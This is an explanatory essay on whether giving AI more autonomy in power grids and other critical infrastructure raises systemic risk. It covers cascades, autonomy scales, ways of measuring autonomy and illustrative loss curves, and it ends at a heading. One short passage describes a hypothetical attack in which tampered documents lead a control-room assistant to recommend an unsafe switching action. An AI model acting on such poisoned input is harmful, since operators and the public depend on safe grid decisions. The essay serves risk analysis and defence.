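# When more AI autonomy raises systemic risk in critical infrastructure

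## Critical infrastructure, cascading failure and the automation already in place

Critical infrastructure consists of the systems whose disruption would seriously harm public safety, health, the economy or security, such as electricity, water, transport and payments. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey from the Australian science agency CSIRO, describes these systems as dependent on one another in complicated ways, with much old equipment and little tolerance for failure. Machines have operated parts of them without human approval for decades. With AI, operators could hand over more tasks, from forecasting tomorrow's demand to switching lines and power stations in real time. Automation usually makes these systems safer, but several lines of research suggest that past some point more AI autonomy makes large failures more likely or more severe.

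### From one failed line to a blackout

Suppose three identical power lines run in parallel and together carry 240 megawatts (MW) to a city. Each carries 80 MW and is rated for 100. One line sags into a tree and trips, meaning that a protective device disconnects it. Its load shifts to the other two almost instantly, without anyone switching anything, because current divides among the available paths according to their electrical properties. Each remaining line now carries 120 MW, a fifth above its rating. If the overload lasts, one of them heats up, sags and trips too. The last line then has to carry all 240 MW, so it also trips and the city loses its supply.

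A cascade is a sequence of failures in which each makes the next more likely. Systemic risk is the risk that a failure spreads this way through connected parts and disables much of a system, rather than the risk that one part fails.

The two risks can move in opposite directions. Suppose the lines used to carry 60 MW each, 180 MW in total. When one failed, the others rose to 90 MW each, within their rating, and the city's supply was unaffected. The operator then improves maintenance so that lines trip half as often, and because of that record raises the transfer to 240 MW. Single failures are now rarer, but any one of them can start a blackout. Grid operators guard against this with a rule called N-1, which requires the network to survive the loss of any one element. In this example, it caps the transfer at 200 MW. N-1 gives less protection against a common-mode failure, in which several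 components fail together because they share a cause, such as the same storm or the same faulty software update.

Resilience is the capacity to absorb a shock, keep essential functions running, recover and adapt. If a person or device cuts off 40 MW of demand before the second line overheats, the two remaining lines carry 100 MW each and stay in service. Some districts lose power for an hour, but the hospital keeps its supply, and only the first line needs repair.

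Failures also spread from one kind of infrastructure to another, as when a power cut stops water pumps. Thapa and colleagues point out that AI could add routes that maps of the physical networks would not show, because two otherwise separate operators may rely on the same model, data or supplier.

### Three kinds of automation

The oldest automation consists of fixed protective devices. A relay measures current and voltage on a power line and opens a circuit breaker when the measurements cross a threshold that engineers set in advance. Automatic load shedding works on the same principle. When demand exceeds generation, the frequency of the alternating current drops below its normal 50 or 60 cycles a second, and relays disconnect blocks of customers at preset frequencies. Automatic trading halts on stock exchanges and the brakes that stop a train after it passes a red signal work similarly.

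These devices act without approval because people are too slow. In a simulation that Tsybina, Brunhoeber and colleagues (2026), in *AgentiGrid*, ran at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in the United States, the normal time to clear a short circuit was 6.25 cycles, or 0.104 seconds. Voltage at the faulted point fell to a twentieth of its nominal value in the meantime. An operator would barely have registered the alarm. Human judgement enters earlier, when engineers choose the setting, and again afterwards, when operators decide how to restore service. (Overheating is a slower business. A line at 120% of its rating may take minutes to sag dangerously, and there a person often does have time to act.)

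A relay's independence is tolerable largely because its action space, the set of actions it is able and permitted to take, is tiny. It can only open a particular breaker or leave it closed. It can still harm the network. In the example, tripping the first line protects it but overloads the other two, and relays have also spread failures in some past blackouts.

Conventional optimisation and control software has a wider reach. The textbook case is economic dispatch, which sets how much each power station should produce. Ignoring transmission losses, the software chooses the output p_i of each station i to minimise total cost, Σ c_i(p_i), while matching total output to demand, Σ p_i = D, and keeping the flow on every line l within its limit, |f_l| ≤ F_l. Stewart, Yockey and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector*, an Idaho National Laboratory report on electricity transmission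 and distribution, class this as mathematical programming combined with expert rules. Some conventional software also acts on its own results. For example, automatic generation control adjusts the output of power stations every few seconds without anyone approving each change.

Engineers can check such software against an objective and limits that they wrote themselves, but they can't count on spare margin, because the cheapest solution tends to lie close to the limits. Tsybina and colleagues used a simulated grid with 10,000 connection points, or "buses". The cheapest dispatch left 25 buses near their voltage limit, and between 32 and 67 buses exceeded it after a fault. The excess was tiny, at most 0.00044 of nominal voltage, but it is a small-scale example of the 240 MW problem.

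AI systems learn their behaviour from data or plan their own steps towards a goal. A neural network can learn from past weather and demand to forecast load, and reinforcement learning produces a controller by trial and error in a simulator. An agent built on a language model takes a request in ordinary words, picks and runs software tools, and chooses each next step from the results. Engineers do not write the rules that connect input to output in these systems, so confidence has to come from testing, and the rare events that matter most for cascades are the hardest to test. Stewart and colleagues mention a utility that might have only a dozen transformer failures for a model to learn from. Simulated data can fill such gaps, but they warn that it often leaves out unusual cases that occur in the field.

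These kinds of automation overlap. In some hybrid designs, a neural network proposes an action and a physics-based program checks it. Legal definitions blur the categories further. The definition in United States law, which Stewart and colleagues adopt, covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives that people have set. On a plain reading, that includes ordinary dispatch software, so a count of "AI in the grid" depends a good deal on the definition used.

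### What AI does on the grid in 2025 and 2026

The broadest figures on grid operators' use of AI come from International Energy Agency surveys cited in *AI for the Grid*, by the Washington think tank CSIS. Of the operators surveyed, 70% reported using AI for asset management and planning and 54% for grid development, but only 23% in daily operations such as load forecasting. Operators preferred to keep such software in an advisory role. CSIS concludes that AI in electricity is still at the pilot stage, though this describes daily operations better than planning.

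Forecasting is one of the most established uses of AI. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade reporting from 2026, reports that American utilities already use deep learning to predict load and weather. They do so because forecast errors are expensive. Santee Cooper, a public utility in South Carolina that is moving to a Google weather model, told reporters that a one-degree forecast error can shift its demand by about 100 MW, and that a shortfall could cost up to $100,000 an hour. The trade publication Verdict reports that Hydro-Québec runs its AI forecasts beside its older models, has people investigate large disagreements, and expects to retire the old models once it trusts the new ones. A forecast is formally only advice, but operators schedule power stations by it, so an error can reach the grid without anyone knowingly approving a bad action.

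AI is also in regular use for fault detection and maintenance. Con Edison, which supplies New York City, told Utility Dive that it uses AI to find equipment problems before they affect customers, and the New York Power Authority has used it on drone images to manage vegetation near its lines. Entergy Louisiana's system, which draws on smart-meter data, has reportedly prevented 536 outages and more than 48,000 outage minutes. Stewart and colleagues repeat these figures from the trade press, and the figures should carry limited weight, partly because the number of outages prevented can only be estimated. Their account also mixes predicting which transformers will fail, so that crews can replace them, with rerouting power automatically, and only the rerouting would be AI that executes.

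Assistants for operators are mostly at an earlier stage. California's grid operator is piloting one that searches free-form outage reports, matches them with sensor and weather data, and summarises what matters. According to AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads*, Pacific Northwest National Laboratory and Amazon Web Services plan to test similar tools in the laboratory's operations centre. Vendors are already selling them. In July, Emerson (2026) announced five agents for power and water plants, including one that ranks alarms when hundreds arrive at once. The company says its agents make recommendations and operators remain in command.

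The newest use is agents that run grid studies. A grid study answers a question before anyone acts, such as whether the network can withstand the loss of a given line next week and which remedy would work best. Analysts gather data, set assumptions, run a simulator, examine the results, and repeat with another scenario. Picault and Goubet (2026), in *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, describe how the French transmission operator RTE wants agents to take over part of this work. They connected language models to RTE's open-source simulator through 34 tools. In their design, a planning agent breaks the request into steps, the analyst approves the plan, and an executing agent runs the simulations and reports back. The analyst must validate again before each new round. They would also limit the tools by role, so that grid operation staff could not alter the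 structure of the network model. In preliminary tests, the agent completed an N-1 analysis on standard test networks and on grids as large as RTE's own. Picault and Goubet leave quantitative benchmarking to later work.

Tsybina and colleagues did measure performance, running three experiments ten times each with four language models, for a total of 120 sessions. In one experiment, the agent added a 100 MW load, about the size of a large data centre, to a weakly connected bus, solved for the cheapest dispatch, and then simulated a short circuit there. In every session, the agent issued the correct commands and its results matched a reference run that a person had set up. However, the prompts specified the bus, the timing of the fault and the criteria to check, and the researchers call the task relatively simple.

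The simulation was correct, but in two sessions the agent's written report gave the bus a starting voltage that belonged to a different bus. As a result, it put the drop from the new load at 0.026 of nominal voltage when it was 0.159. The starting voltage was a real figure from the same case, so a check that only traces numbers to their source would have passed it. An engineer who relied on the report would have underestimated the drop by a factor of six.

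Neither of these agents acts on a live grid. Judging by POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, most of the grid projects that the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 don't either, because they are research awards, including one for an "agentic grid engine". AI does carry out actions on some grids. RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid* mentions operators that have started to use AI to isolate faults. Santee Cooper intends to let agents carry out multi-step processes on their own, though it declined to tell Utility Dive which processes. But Stewart and colleagues find that the industry is still cautious about fully autonomous grid optimisation.

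An AI system that only gives advice can also cause harm. Thapa and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which an attacker tampers with documents that feed a control-room assistant. The assistant recommends a switching action that looks routine but is unsafe, and a tired operator, who is nominally the decision-maker, approves it.

Fear of blackouts is one of several things holding back deployment. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, quotes an expert who believes that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had done and why. In E&E News' *AI could make power grid more efficient — if utilities can persuade regulators*, advocates of the technology blame regulators, who they say have turned down such tools for years. Regulators also lack basic information. In September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission ordered utilities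 to file a complete inventory of their AI and conceded that the extent of its use "remains unclear".

Doing without AI also carries risks, which Stewart and colleagues try to compare with the risks of using it. Of the uses they compare, they give autonomous grid control, in which AI changes protection settings and responds to disturbances by itself, the highest consequence rating if the AI is attacked or corrupted. They rate the consequence of doing without it as moderate, because growing complexity may exceed what human operators can manage. For fault detection, they rate the consequence of doing without AI as high, because it would mean larger outages, slower restoration and more danger from fallen lines. These ratings are expert judgements of how bad an outcome would be, not how often it would happen, so they cannot show whether using AI or doing without it is riskier.

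One view of that balance is that risk falls steadily as autonomy grows, because AI, like relays, detects trouble sooner and acts faster than people can. The other is that risk falls at first and then rises, as systems that can take a wider range of actions behave in ways nobody foresaw and people lose the ability to intervene. RAND's modelling gives some support to each view. In a simulated week of bitter cold in Europe, AI that managed heating and cooling in large buildings more than doubled energy reserves. In separate simulations of a grid, performance began to decline as more operators had AI, but this result concerns how many operators use AI rather than how much any one system may do by itself. For a particular function on a particular network, does risk keep falling as operators give AI more autonomy, or does it fall and then rise?

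## What a level of autonomy is and how it can be measured

A system's level of autonomy for a given function is how much it may decide and carry out without a person's approval. The definition has to name the function because the same software may set voltages by itself but need permission to open a circuit breaker, so it has a level for each function rather than one overall.

### Scales of autonomy

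The best-known scale comes from *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), which reviewed how people control remote underwater vehicles and their robotic arms. It set out ten ways to divide a decision between a person and a computer. At level 1 the person does everything. From level 2 to level 4 the computer moves from offering options to recommending one. At level 5 it carries out its recommendation if the person approves, and at level 6 it goes ahead unless the person stops it in time. From level 7 up, it acts before telling the person what it did. At level 7 it always reports afterwards, at level 8 it reports only if the person asks, and at level 9 it reports only if it judges a report worthwhile. At level 10 it decides everything.

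For infrastructure, the step from level 5 to level 6 probably deserves the most attention, because at level 6 an action goes ahead if a distracted operator does nothing, whereas at level 5 it does not.

The ten levels barely describe software that only gathers or interprets information. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) therefore splits a job into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. Designers can automate each stage to a different degree. A load forecaster is highly automated in the first two stages and not at all in the last two. When an operator closes a motor-driven switch from a control room, only the last stage is automated, since the person reads the situation and decides what to do. A protective relay is fully automated in all four stages.

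*An Autonomy Aware Metamodel for Human AI Collaboration in Software Engineering* (2026) divides the job differently, separating who carries out a task, who breaks it into parts, who starts it, and who may change the division of work between people and AI. The last two matter for infrastructure too. The French grid-study agents wait for an analyst's request, while a voltage controller starts work whenever a measurement drifts. A system that could rewrite its own approval rules would have a kind of authority that the 1978 scale doesn't cover.

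These scales describe a design better than they predict what people will do with it. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study how people work with automation, agree with fellow researcher Kaber that such models may not describe how operators behave in complex systems. The models' predictions often don't match what researchers observe in real settings.

Regulators and engineers more often talk about oversight modes, which Sharma and Pursiainen (2026), in *Resilience Meets Autonomy*, define by the person's role:

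- Human in the loop: the system cannot proceed until a person approves.
- Human on the loop: the system acts by itself while a person watches and can interrupt it, override it or take back control.
- Human out of the loop: nobody takes part routinely, although the system still works within safety constraints and fallback arrangements that designers set beforehand.
- Human in command: people set the goals, the safety limits and the thresholds at which the system must call on them.

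The first three modes form a sequence, but human in command isn't part of it. An engineer who sets the limits in the morning is in command, and may spend the rest of the day in, on or out of the loop. Sharma and Pursiainen also expect one system to use several modes at once, depending on the function.

The scale closest to today's AI agents comes from communication networks and cloud services. Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps*, describe a ladder with four rungs. A copilot can only read, so it searches and summarises. An analyst runs diagnostic queries and reports a probable cause. A planner-executor drafts changes and may apply a few approved kinds. A closed-loop controller detects a problem, acts and checks the result continuously, within a narrow range of permitted actions. They write rung k as

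A_k = (T_k^read, T_k^write, G_k),

where the first two terms are the sets of tools the agent may use to read from the system and to change it, and G_k is the set of checks it cannot bypass, such as a policy test or a person's approval. A fuller version adds the evidence the agent must collect, its duties to reverse a bad change, and budgets. One budget is a ceiling on the estimated probability that an action will break a rule.

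An auditor can check a rung against a list of access permissions, which is harder to do with "collaborator" or "level 6". But each higher rung adds both freedom and safeguards. If closed-loop systems turned out to fail less often than planner-executors, nobody could tell from the rungs alone which had made the difference. Bilal and colleagues say that failures become more severe higher up the ladder, but they describe this as a qualitative rule that they have not measured.

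They also placed 13 published systems on the ladder. One was a copilot, seven were analysts and five were planner-executors; none demonstrated broad closed-loop control with independent assurance. Four of the five planner-executors had carried out changes of some kind, mostly in controlled settings. No study tested the whole process of proposing a change, checking it independently, executing it and reversing it. The sample is small and the researchers did not have two people classify the systems independently, so the counts give only a rough picture of the field.

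### Why one number misleads

A relay that acts without human approval and reports afterwards is at about level 7 on the 1978 scale. An assistant that can recommend any switching order on a national grid is at level 4. The relay ranks higher, but it can only open one breaker, while a bad recommendation from the assistant could black out a region if an operator accepts it.

Authority and action space vary separately. A system can have full authority over a narrow action space, as the relay does, or slight authority over a wide one. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) illustrates this with two office software agents. One can only use a calculator but has high autonomy because it runs all day without supervision. The other has many tools and can do more, but its autonomy is lower because it stops to ask for feedback. The paper calls the range of things an agent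 can do its "agency" and argues that developers should control agency and autonomy separately.

Even the level names are ambiguous. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of definitions and metrics, lists one scale that names levels after the AI's role and another, from Feng and colleagues, that names them after the user's. "Consultant" is level 2 on the first scale, where it means an AI that gives substantial help when a person calls on it, and level 3 on the second, where it means a person who advises while the agent leads. A regulator told that a utility has a "level 3 consultant" would therefore need to know which scale the utility used.

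### Components that operators can count

Reporting several measurements side by side is more informative. The easiest to collect is the share of executed actions that had no human approval, which can be calculated from a log alone. If people approve every action the system escalates, this share equals one minus the escalation rate, which is the share of proposed actions that go to a person for approval. However, it gives every action the same weight. Suppose a controller makes 10,000 small voltage adjustments by itself and asks before each of three line switches. Its share is 99.97%. If the operator then lets it switch lines without asking, the share rises by only 0.03 percentage points, to 100%, even though the controller has much more authority.

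The action space, the set of different commands the system can send, therefore needs its own measurement. Engineers can count these commands from the system's permissions. They also need to know how reversible each command is, including how long it takes to undo and what effects remain afterwards. A breaker opened by mistake can be closed within seconds, but a water-treatment pump that stopped when it lost power may take much longer to restart.

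The time between human interventions shows how long a system runs on its own. It should come with a count of actions, because systems act at very different speeds. A controller that acts every four seconds takes 150 actions in ten minutes, while an agent that runs grid studies might finish three simulations.

The hardest component to measure is how far a single action's effects reach. Engineers can estimate it in a simulator by making the wrong move, running the network forward and recording the demand that loses supply. For an action a, the reach is

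R(a) = max L(a, s), taken over the network states s that the operator considers credible,

where L is the number of megawatts lost when a goes wrong in state s. In the earlier example of three parallel lines, the reach of wrongly opening one is zero at 60 MW a line and 240 MW at 80 MW a line. Reach depends on the state of the network as much as on the AI, and an estimate will be too low if the operator has left out the state that eventually occurs.

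Each of these components can describe what a system is permitted to do or what it has done so far. The two can differ a lot in infrastructure, where a system might first use a permission during a blackout, years after receiving it.

### Attempts to measure the autonomy of AI agents

Feng and colleagues define autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without its user. Their five levels, from lowest to highest, are named after the user's role. An operator plans the work and asks the agent for help. A collaborator shares the planning and the work with the agent. A consultant gives feedback while the agent leads. An approver hears from the agent only when it is stuck or needs approval for a consequential action. An observer can watch and press an emergency off-switch. The user may be another AI agent, so a low level does not guarantee that a person is involved. For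 infrastructure, human involvement would need to be stated separately.

To find an agent's level, Feng and colleagues propose an "assisted evaluation". The evaluator chooses a pass mark and first runs the agent on a set of tasks with no help. If the agent passes, it is at level 5. If it fails, the evaluator adds approvals, then advice, then closer collaboration, until it passes. The least help it needed to pass determines its level. Feng and colleagues offer this as a sketch and report no results from it.

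The test measures how little help an agent needs, which is closer to capability than to authority, even though the same paper argues that autonomy is a design decision separate from capability. A very capable agent would score 5 even if its owner insisted on approving every step. The paper's levels are more useful for describing an existing arrangement, and *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) uses them this way to help sort companies' in-house agents into risk tiers.

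Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on usage data. The company examined whole sessions of Claude Code, its programming agent, and timed each turn from when the agent began work until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user. It also sampled 998,481 tool calls, such as running code or sending a message, made by agents that other companies had built on its models. It could not link these calls into sessions, so it used its model Claude to assess each call in context.

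The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. Turns at the 99.9th percentile grew from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then shortened somewhat. The growth was smooth across model releases, which Anthropic takes as a sign that users were learning to trust the agent and that better models were not the only cause.

Supervision also changed with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval about 20% of the time, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. In the terms defined above, many had moved from human-in-the-loop to human-on-the-loop supervision.

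Claude classified 73% of the sampled tool calls as having a human in the loop in some way, and only 0.8% as irreversible. The 73% is probably too high, because in manual checks Claude had sometimes labeled calls as having human involvement when there was none. Humans were involved in 67% of calls on highly complex tasks, compared with 87% on the simplest tasks.

Claude also scored each call from 1 to 10 for autonomy and for risk, and calls with more autonomy did not always carry more risk. Automated checks on whether a system was running averaged 8.0 for autonomy and 1.1 for risk. Moving containers of metallic sodium and other reactive chemicals in a laboratory averaged 2.9 for autonomy and 4.8 for risk. Anthropic treats these scores as rough comparisons, and some of the calls may have come from simulations.

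The method is more useful to a grid or water operator than the numbers. Nearly half of the calls were for software engineering, where a programmer can test code before releasing it, but an operator cannot try out a switching sequence on the live network first. The data come from one company's models and do not include reach.

### Autonomy, capability and adoption share

Capability is what a system can do, regardless of what it is permitted to do. A widely cited measure is the time horizon from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. A model's time horizon is the length of task it can complete with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Anthropic cites METR's figure of nearly five hours for its Claude Opus 4.5. The latest usable figure, in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (May 2026), is at least 16 hours for an early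 version of Claude Mythos Preview. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks and described its June figures for a later model as not robust.

Anthropic compares the five-hour figure with the longest turns in Claude Code, which last about 42 minutes, and concludes that people give models less freedom than the models could handle. It also warns that the two numbers aren't directly comparable, since METR's measures how hard a task is for people and the other measures elapsed time. The inference is even weaker for infrastructure, because no operator would let a system reconnect power lines with a 50% success rate. A system can also have authority without much capability. A relay, for example, couldn't complete any of METR's tasks but can open its breaker without human approval.

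Adoption share is the fraction of operators in a network that use AI for a given function. The survey finding that 23% of grid operators use AI in daily operations is a rough measure of adoption share, and it doesn't measure what the AI may do unasked. According to a later Anthropic report, the share of projects on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code, with activity by coding agents has more than doubled since late 2025. This is also growth in adoption, and it could have happened without any agent gaining more autonomy. Suppose 20 operators share a grid. If all of them use AI only for advice, adoption is 100% but autonomy is low. If one gives AI full control and the others use no AI, adoption is 5%, but autonomy at that one operator is high.

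### One system in three roles

A hypothetical regional grid has 40 adjustable transformers. An AI system reads the network's measurements and works out a voltage setting for each transformer. At first it only recommends the settings, and operators enter them.

Later the operator lets the model change settings within limits, one step at a time. It proposes 200 changes a day and makes 196 of them without approval. The other four would exceed the limits, so it submits them to people, who approve them. In the third role, it keeps this job and can also close any of 60 breakers without approval to reconnect lines after a blackout. There is one blackout in the year, and restoring supply takes 30 reconnections over an hour. The operator uses the same model in all three roles, so its capability does not change.

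| Measure | Advises on voltage | Changes voltage within limits | Also reconnects lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level on Sheridan and Verplank's scale | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Stages automated (Parasuraman and colleagues) | First two; suggests a choice in the third | All four | All four |
| Oversight mode (Sharma and Pursiainen) | In the loop | On the loop | On the loop |
| Rung (Bilal and colleagues) | Between analyst and planner-executor | Closed-loop controller | Closed-loop controller |
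| User's role (Feng and colleagues) | Operator | Approver | Approver |
| Share of actions without approval, over the year | 0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |
| Single commands it can execute | 0 | 80 (40 transformers, up or down) | 140 |
| Typical run between interventions | None | 49 changes in about 6 hours | The same, plus 30 reconnections in an hour |
| Time to undo a mistake | Depends on the operator | About a minute | Seconds for the breaker, hours if the grid collapses again |
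| Reach of one wrong action | None unless a person acts on it | Slightly wrong voltage for 20 MW of customers | Loss of up to 400 MW already restored |

The scales all distinguish the first role from the second, but not the second from the third. Yet in the third role, one mistake can cause another blackout. If the AI reconnects a large block of customers before enough power stations are running, the frequency drops, relays start to disconnect load, and the part of the grid that crews have already restored may go down again. The order of the steps matters too, and with 60 breakers there are 205,320 possible sequences for the first three.

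The second role also looks safer than it is when judged by the reach of a single action. A wrong step on one transformer has little effect, but if all 40 step up during a power shortage to hold their customers' voltage steady, they draw more current through an already weak network and lower its voltage further.

Suppose the operator requires a person to approve every reconnection. The system is then in the loop for restoration and on the loop for voltage, and it loses all the authority it gained in the third role. Over the year, the share of its actions taken without approval falls from 98.00% to 97.96%. A study that compared risk with that share alone would treat the two arrangements as practically the same.

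## What it would mean for autonomy to pass a threshold

People who warn that AI autonomy could pass a threshold in a power grid or a payment system may mean any of four things. At a turning point, risk stops falling and begins to rise as autonomy increases. At a break-even point, risk has climbed back to where it was without the added autonomy. At a tipping point, the system changes abruptly for the worse and stays that way even after the operator reduces autonomy again. A tolerance limit is the level of autonomy that someone has decided should not be exceeded. The first three are facts about the system that people can be wrong about, while a tolerance limit is a decision that may be unwise but can't be discovered by studying the system.

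### A loss curve with invented numbers

Take one function on one network, such as restoring supply after a blackout, and rank the possible arrangements from a person doing everything (a = 0) to a system that never needs approval (a = 1). Suppose that the expected loss in a year, in millions of dollars, is

L(a) = 100(1 − a) + k·a³.

Expected loss is the probability-weighted average of the losses that could occur in the year. The term 100(1 − a) represents routine losses, such as small outages and slow repairs, which fall steadily as autonomy increases. The term k·a³ is the expected loss from the rare, widespread failures that autonomy adds. It starts small but grows quickly, because doubling a multiplies it by eight. The numbers are made up, and only the shape of the curve matters.

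| Level of autonomy, a | Loss if k = 150 | Loss if k = 60 | Loss if k = 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 0.25 | 77 | 76 | 75 |
| 0.5 | 69 | 58 | 54 |
| 0.75 | 88 | 50 | 38 |
| 1 | 150 | 60 | 30 |

At the turning point, a little more autonomy adds as much widespread loss as it removes in routine loss. The slope of the curve, −100 + 3k·a², is zero there, so a = √(100/3k). With k = 150, the turning point is about 0.47, where the loss is 69.

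The break-even point, where L(a) returns to its no-autonomy value of 100, is a = √(100/k), or about 0.82 when k = 150. With the same k, the loss at full autonomy is 150. Between 0.47 and 0.82, an operator could easily misread its own results. At 0.75 it loses 88 a year, which is better than the 100 it lost before it had AI but worse than the 69 it lost at 0.47. It would notice the problem only by comparing each step with the one before.

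With k = 60, there is a turning point at about 0.75 but no break-even point. Full autonomy is much safer than none (60 against 100) but somewhat less safe than stopping at three quarters. In this network, the AI could therefore be safer than the people it replaced and still have too much autonomy.

With k = 30, the loss keeps falling as autonomy increases, reaching 30 at full autonomy. A turning point below full autonomy exists only if k is more than about 33, and a break-even point only if k is more than 100.

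### Tipping points and tolerance limits

This curve has no tipping point. With k = 150, an operator that cuts autonomy from 0.9 to 0.47 brings its annual loss straight back to 69. A tipping point requires a further change that does not reverse. Suppose that once autonomy passes 0.8, the operator closes its manual control room and the staff who could restore supply by hand leave. Routine losses without autonomy would then be 160 rather than 100. The annual loss at 0.8 would jump from 97 to 109, and cutting autonomy to 0.47 would bring it down only to 100, not 69. The turning point would also move from 0.47 to about 0.60, so an operator that looked only at the new figures would conclude that it should keep more autonomy than it originally needed.

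Lost skills are a plausible cause of such a change. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that long use of AI wears down the abilities people need to oversee it. Modellers use the term hysteresis for dependence on the path taken. In the model in *Optimal automation under overdispersed discrete risk* (Cha, Han and colleagues, 2025), firms that automate during a crisis need not fully reverse course when calm returns, because adjustment is costly. This is hysteresis in the level of automation, but a tipping point requires the damage to persist as well.

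Tolerance limits are easier to find because they are written down. *When Not to Automate*, a 2026 proposal for organisations that automate their work, gives a warning when automated steps make up 80% of a process's working time, unless regulation requires a person at some step. The 80% figure is a rule chosen for managers, not a finding that danger begins there, just as grid engineers chose the "1" in the N-1 rule.

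Choosing a limit requires judging whether a risk is acceptable, which Gipiškis, San Joaquin and colleagues (2024) describe as both a moral and a technical judgement in *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures*, a catalogue written to support AI standards. Engineers in mature industries can often look up an approved threshold in a standard, but no such threshold exists yet for general-purpose AI. Gipiškis and colleagues argue that under the EU's AI Act, a company's safety team or managers shouldn't settle the moral part alone.

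A limit on loss can also rule out too little autonomy. If a regulator accepts a loss of at most 75 a year and k = 150, the operator has to keep a between about 0.28 and 0.64, so both leaving everything to people and full autonomy would exceed the limit.

### The argument for a turning point

Without the invented numbers, the argument is:

1. Autonomy reduces routine losses.
2. It also adds rare, widespread losses, and these grow faster than autonomy does.
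3. Past some level, the added widespread losses outweigh the routine losses saved.

If all of this is true, risk falls and then rises.

The claim about routine losses would be false for a function that people already perform well, or one where the AI makes as many everyday mistakes as it prevents. It could also be false if the operator uses the gain to run the system harder, as when better maintenance led the operator of the three parallel power lines to load them more heavily. In *Exploring Complex Systems Aspects of Blackout Risk and Mitigation*, Newman, Carreras and colleagues studied this kind of response in a simulated transmission system that its owners keep upgrading. Measures against failure could move the system to a new balance in which blackouts of all sizes were rarer but the ratio of large to small ones was unchanged. In some cases, though, efforts to prevent small blackouts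 backfired.

The claim about widespread losses is more doubtful, and it has two parts. The first is that autonomy adds such losses at all. It may not if the system can take only a narrow range of actions, or if fast actions such as shedding load stop more cascades than they start. Cha and colleagues assume the opposite in their model, where automation reduces both ordinary and extreme losses. Thapa and colleagues leave the question of when AI amplifies failures rather than dampening them to future research. In finance there is at least a worked-out theory. *Artificial intelligence and financial crises* (Danielsson and Uthemann, 2024) uses game theory to argue that AI makes crises faster and more severe, because institutions that share data and react quickly have stronger reasons to act alike.

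Failures that coincide aren't necessarily a cascade. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates common-mode failure, which comes from a shared weakness, from disruption that spreads from one service to another. Operators can address a shared weakness by using different models, and a spreading failure by loosening the connections between services. A shared weakness can cause widespread loss without making failures more frequent. Suppose 20 operators each fail once in 20 years. If the failures are independent, the region sees about one a year and neighbours can help. If all 20 run the same faulty model, the region might have no failures for 19 years and then 20 at once, which is the same average.

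The other part is that the added losses accelerate. One possible reason is that automated functions interact. Three functions make three pairs in which one could interfere with the other, and ten make 45. *When Not to Automate* adds that automating several steps may weaken the whole process even if each is safe to automate on its own, as dependencies multiply and people forget how to do the work by hand.

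The argument depends heavily on this acceleration. If widespread loss grew only in proportion to autonomy, as k·a, the total would be a straight line, and the safest choice would always be one end or the other. If it rose quickly at first and then levelled off, the middle would be the worst place to be. For example, 100(1 − a) + 50√a rises from 100 to about 106 at a = 0.06 and then falls to 50 at full autonomy. An operator on that curve who moved cautiously, one small step at a time, would see its losses rise at first and might give up too early. (Acceleration isn't strictly necessary. If the first steps of autonomy save most of the routine loss and later ones save little, a turning point can appear even though widespread loss grows steadily.)

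Whether widespread loss grows "faster than autonomy does" depends on how autonomy is measured, and autonomy has no natural unit. Relabelling the same arrangements with b = a³ would make widespread loss grow linearly with b and move the turning point from 0.47 to 0.10, but the arrangement at that point would still have the same permissions and the same loss of 69. It is safer to say that each further permission adds more widespread loss, per unit of routine loss it saves, than the permission before it. A statement such as "risk rises above 47% autonomy" means nothing until someone specifies which permissions the system has at that level.

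Whether widespread losses eventually dominate depends on their size, since they may accelerate and still remain too small, as with k = 30. Some network models do have turning points of this general kind. *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks* (Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht, 2011) reports that adding connections between two networks first cut the chance of a large cascade in one of them by 70% and then raised it again. The variable was the number of connections, so the result shows that such a curve is possible in infrastructure but not whether autonomy produces one.

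### A best level of automation is not always a turning point

Papers that calculate an "optimal" level of automation can look like direct support for the argument. Often the optimum comes from somewhere else. Srivastava and Sah (2026), in *Quantifying Automation Risk in High-Automation AI Systems*, write expected loss as

P(F) × P(H | F, A) × E[S | H],

which is the probability that the system fails, times the probability that a failure leads to harm at automation level A, times the average severity of the harm. They assume that the probability of failure does not depend on A. More automation then gives people less chance to catch a failure, so risk rises from the start, and a company should automate anyway up to a point because people are expensive. The best level is where the next cut in operating costs equals the added risk. It goes down when failures are more frequent or more severe,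 and also when oversight becomes cheaper.

That is a sensible way to set a budget, but its optimum trades money against safety. At a turning point as defined here, autonomy improves safety up to that point and reduces it beyond, so even a grid operator with unlimited funds would want some autonomy. Srivastava and Sah acknowledge that their assumption could fail, for example because companies test highly automated systems more thoroughly. Cha and colleagues also find that the best level is below full automation, because of what automation costs to install and adjust.

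### Does risk simply rise with autonomy?

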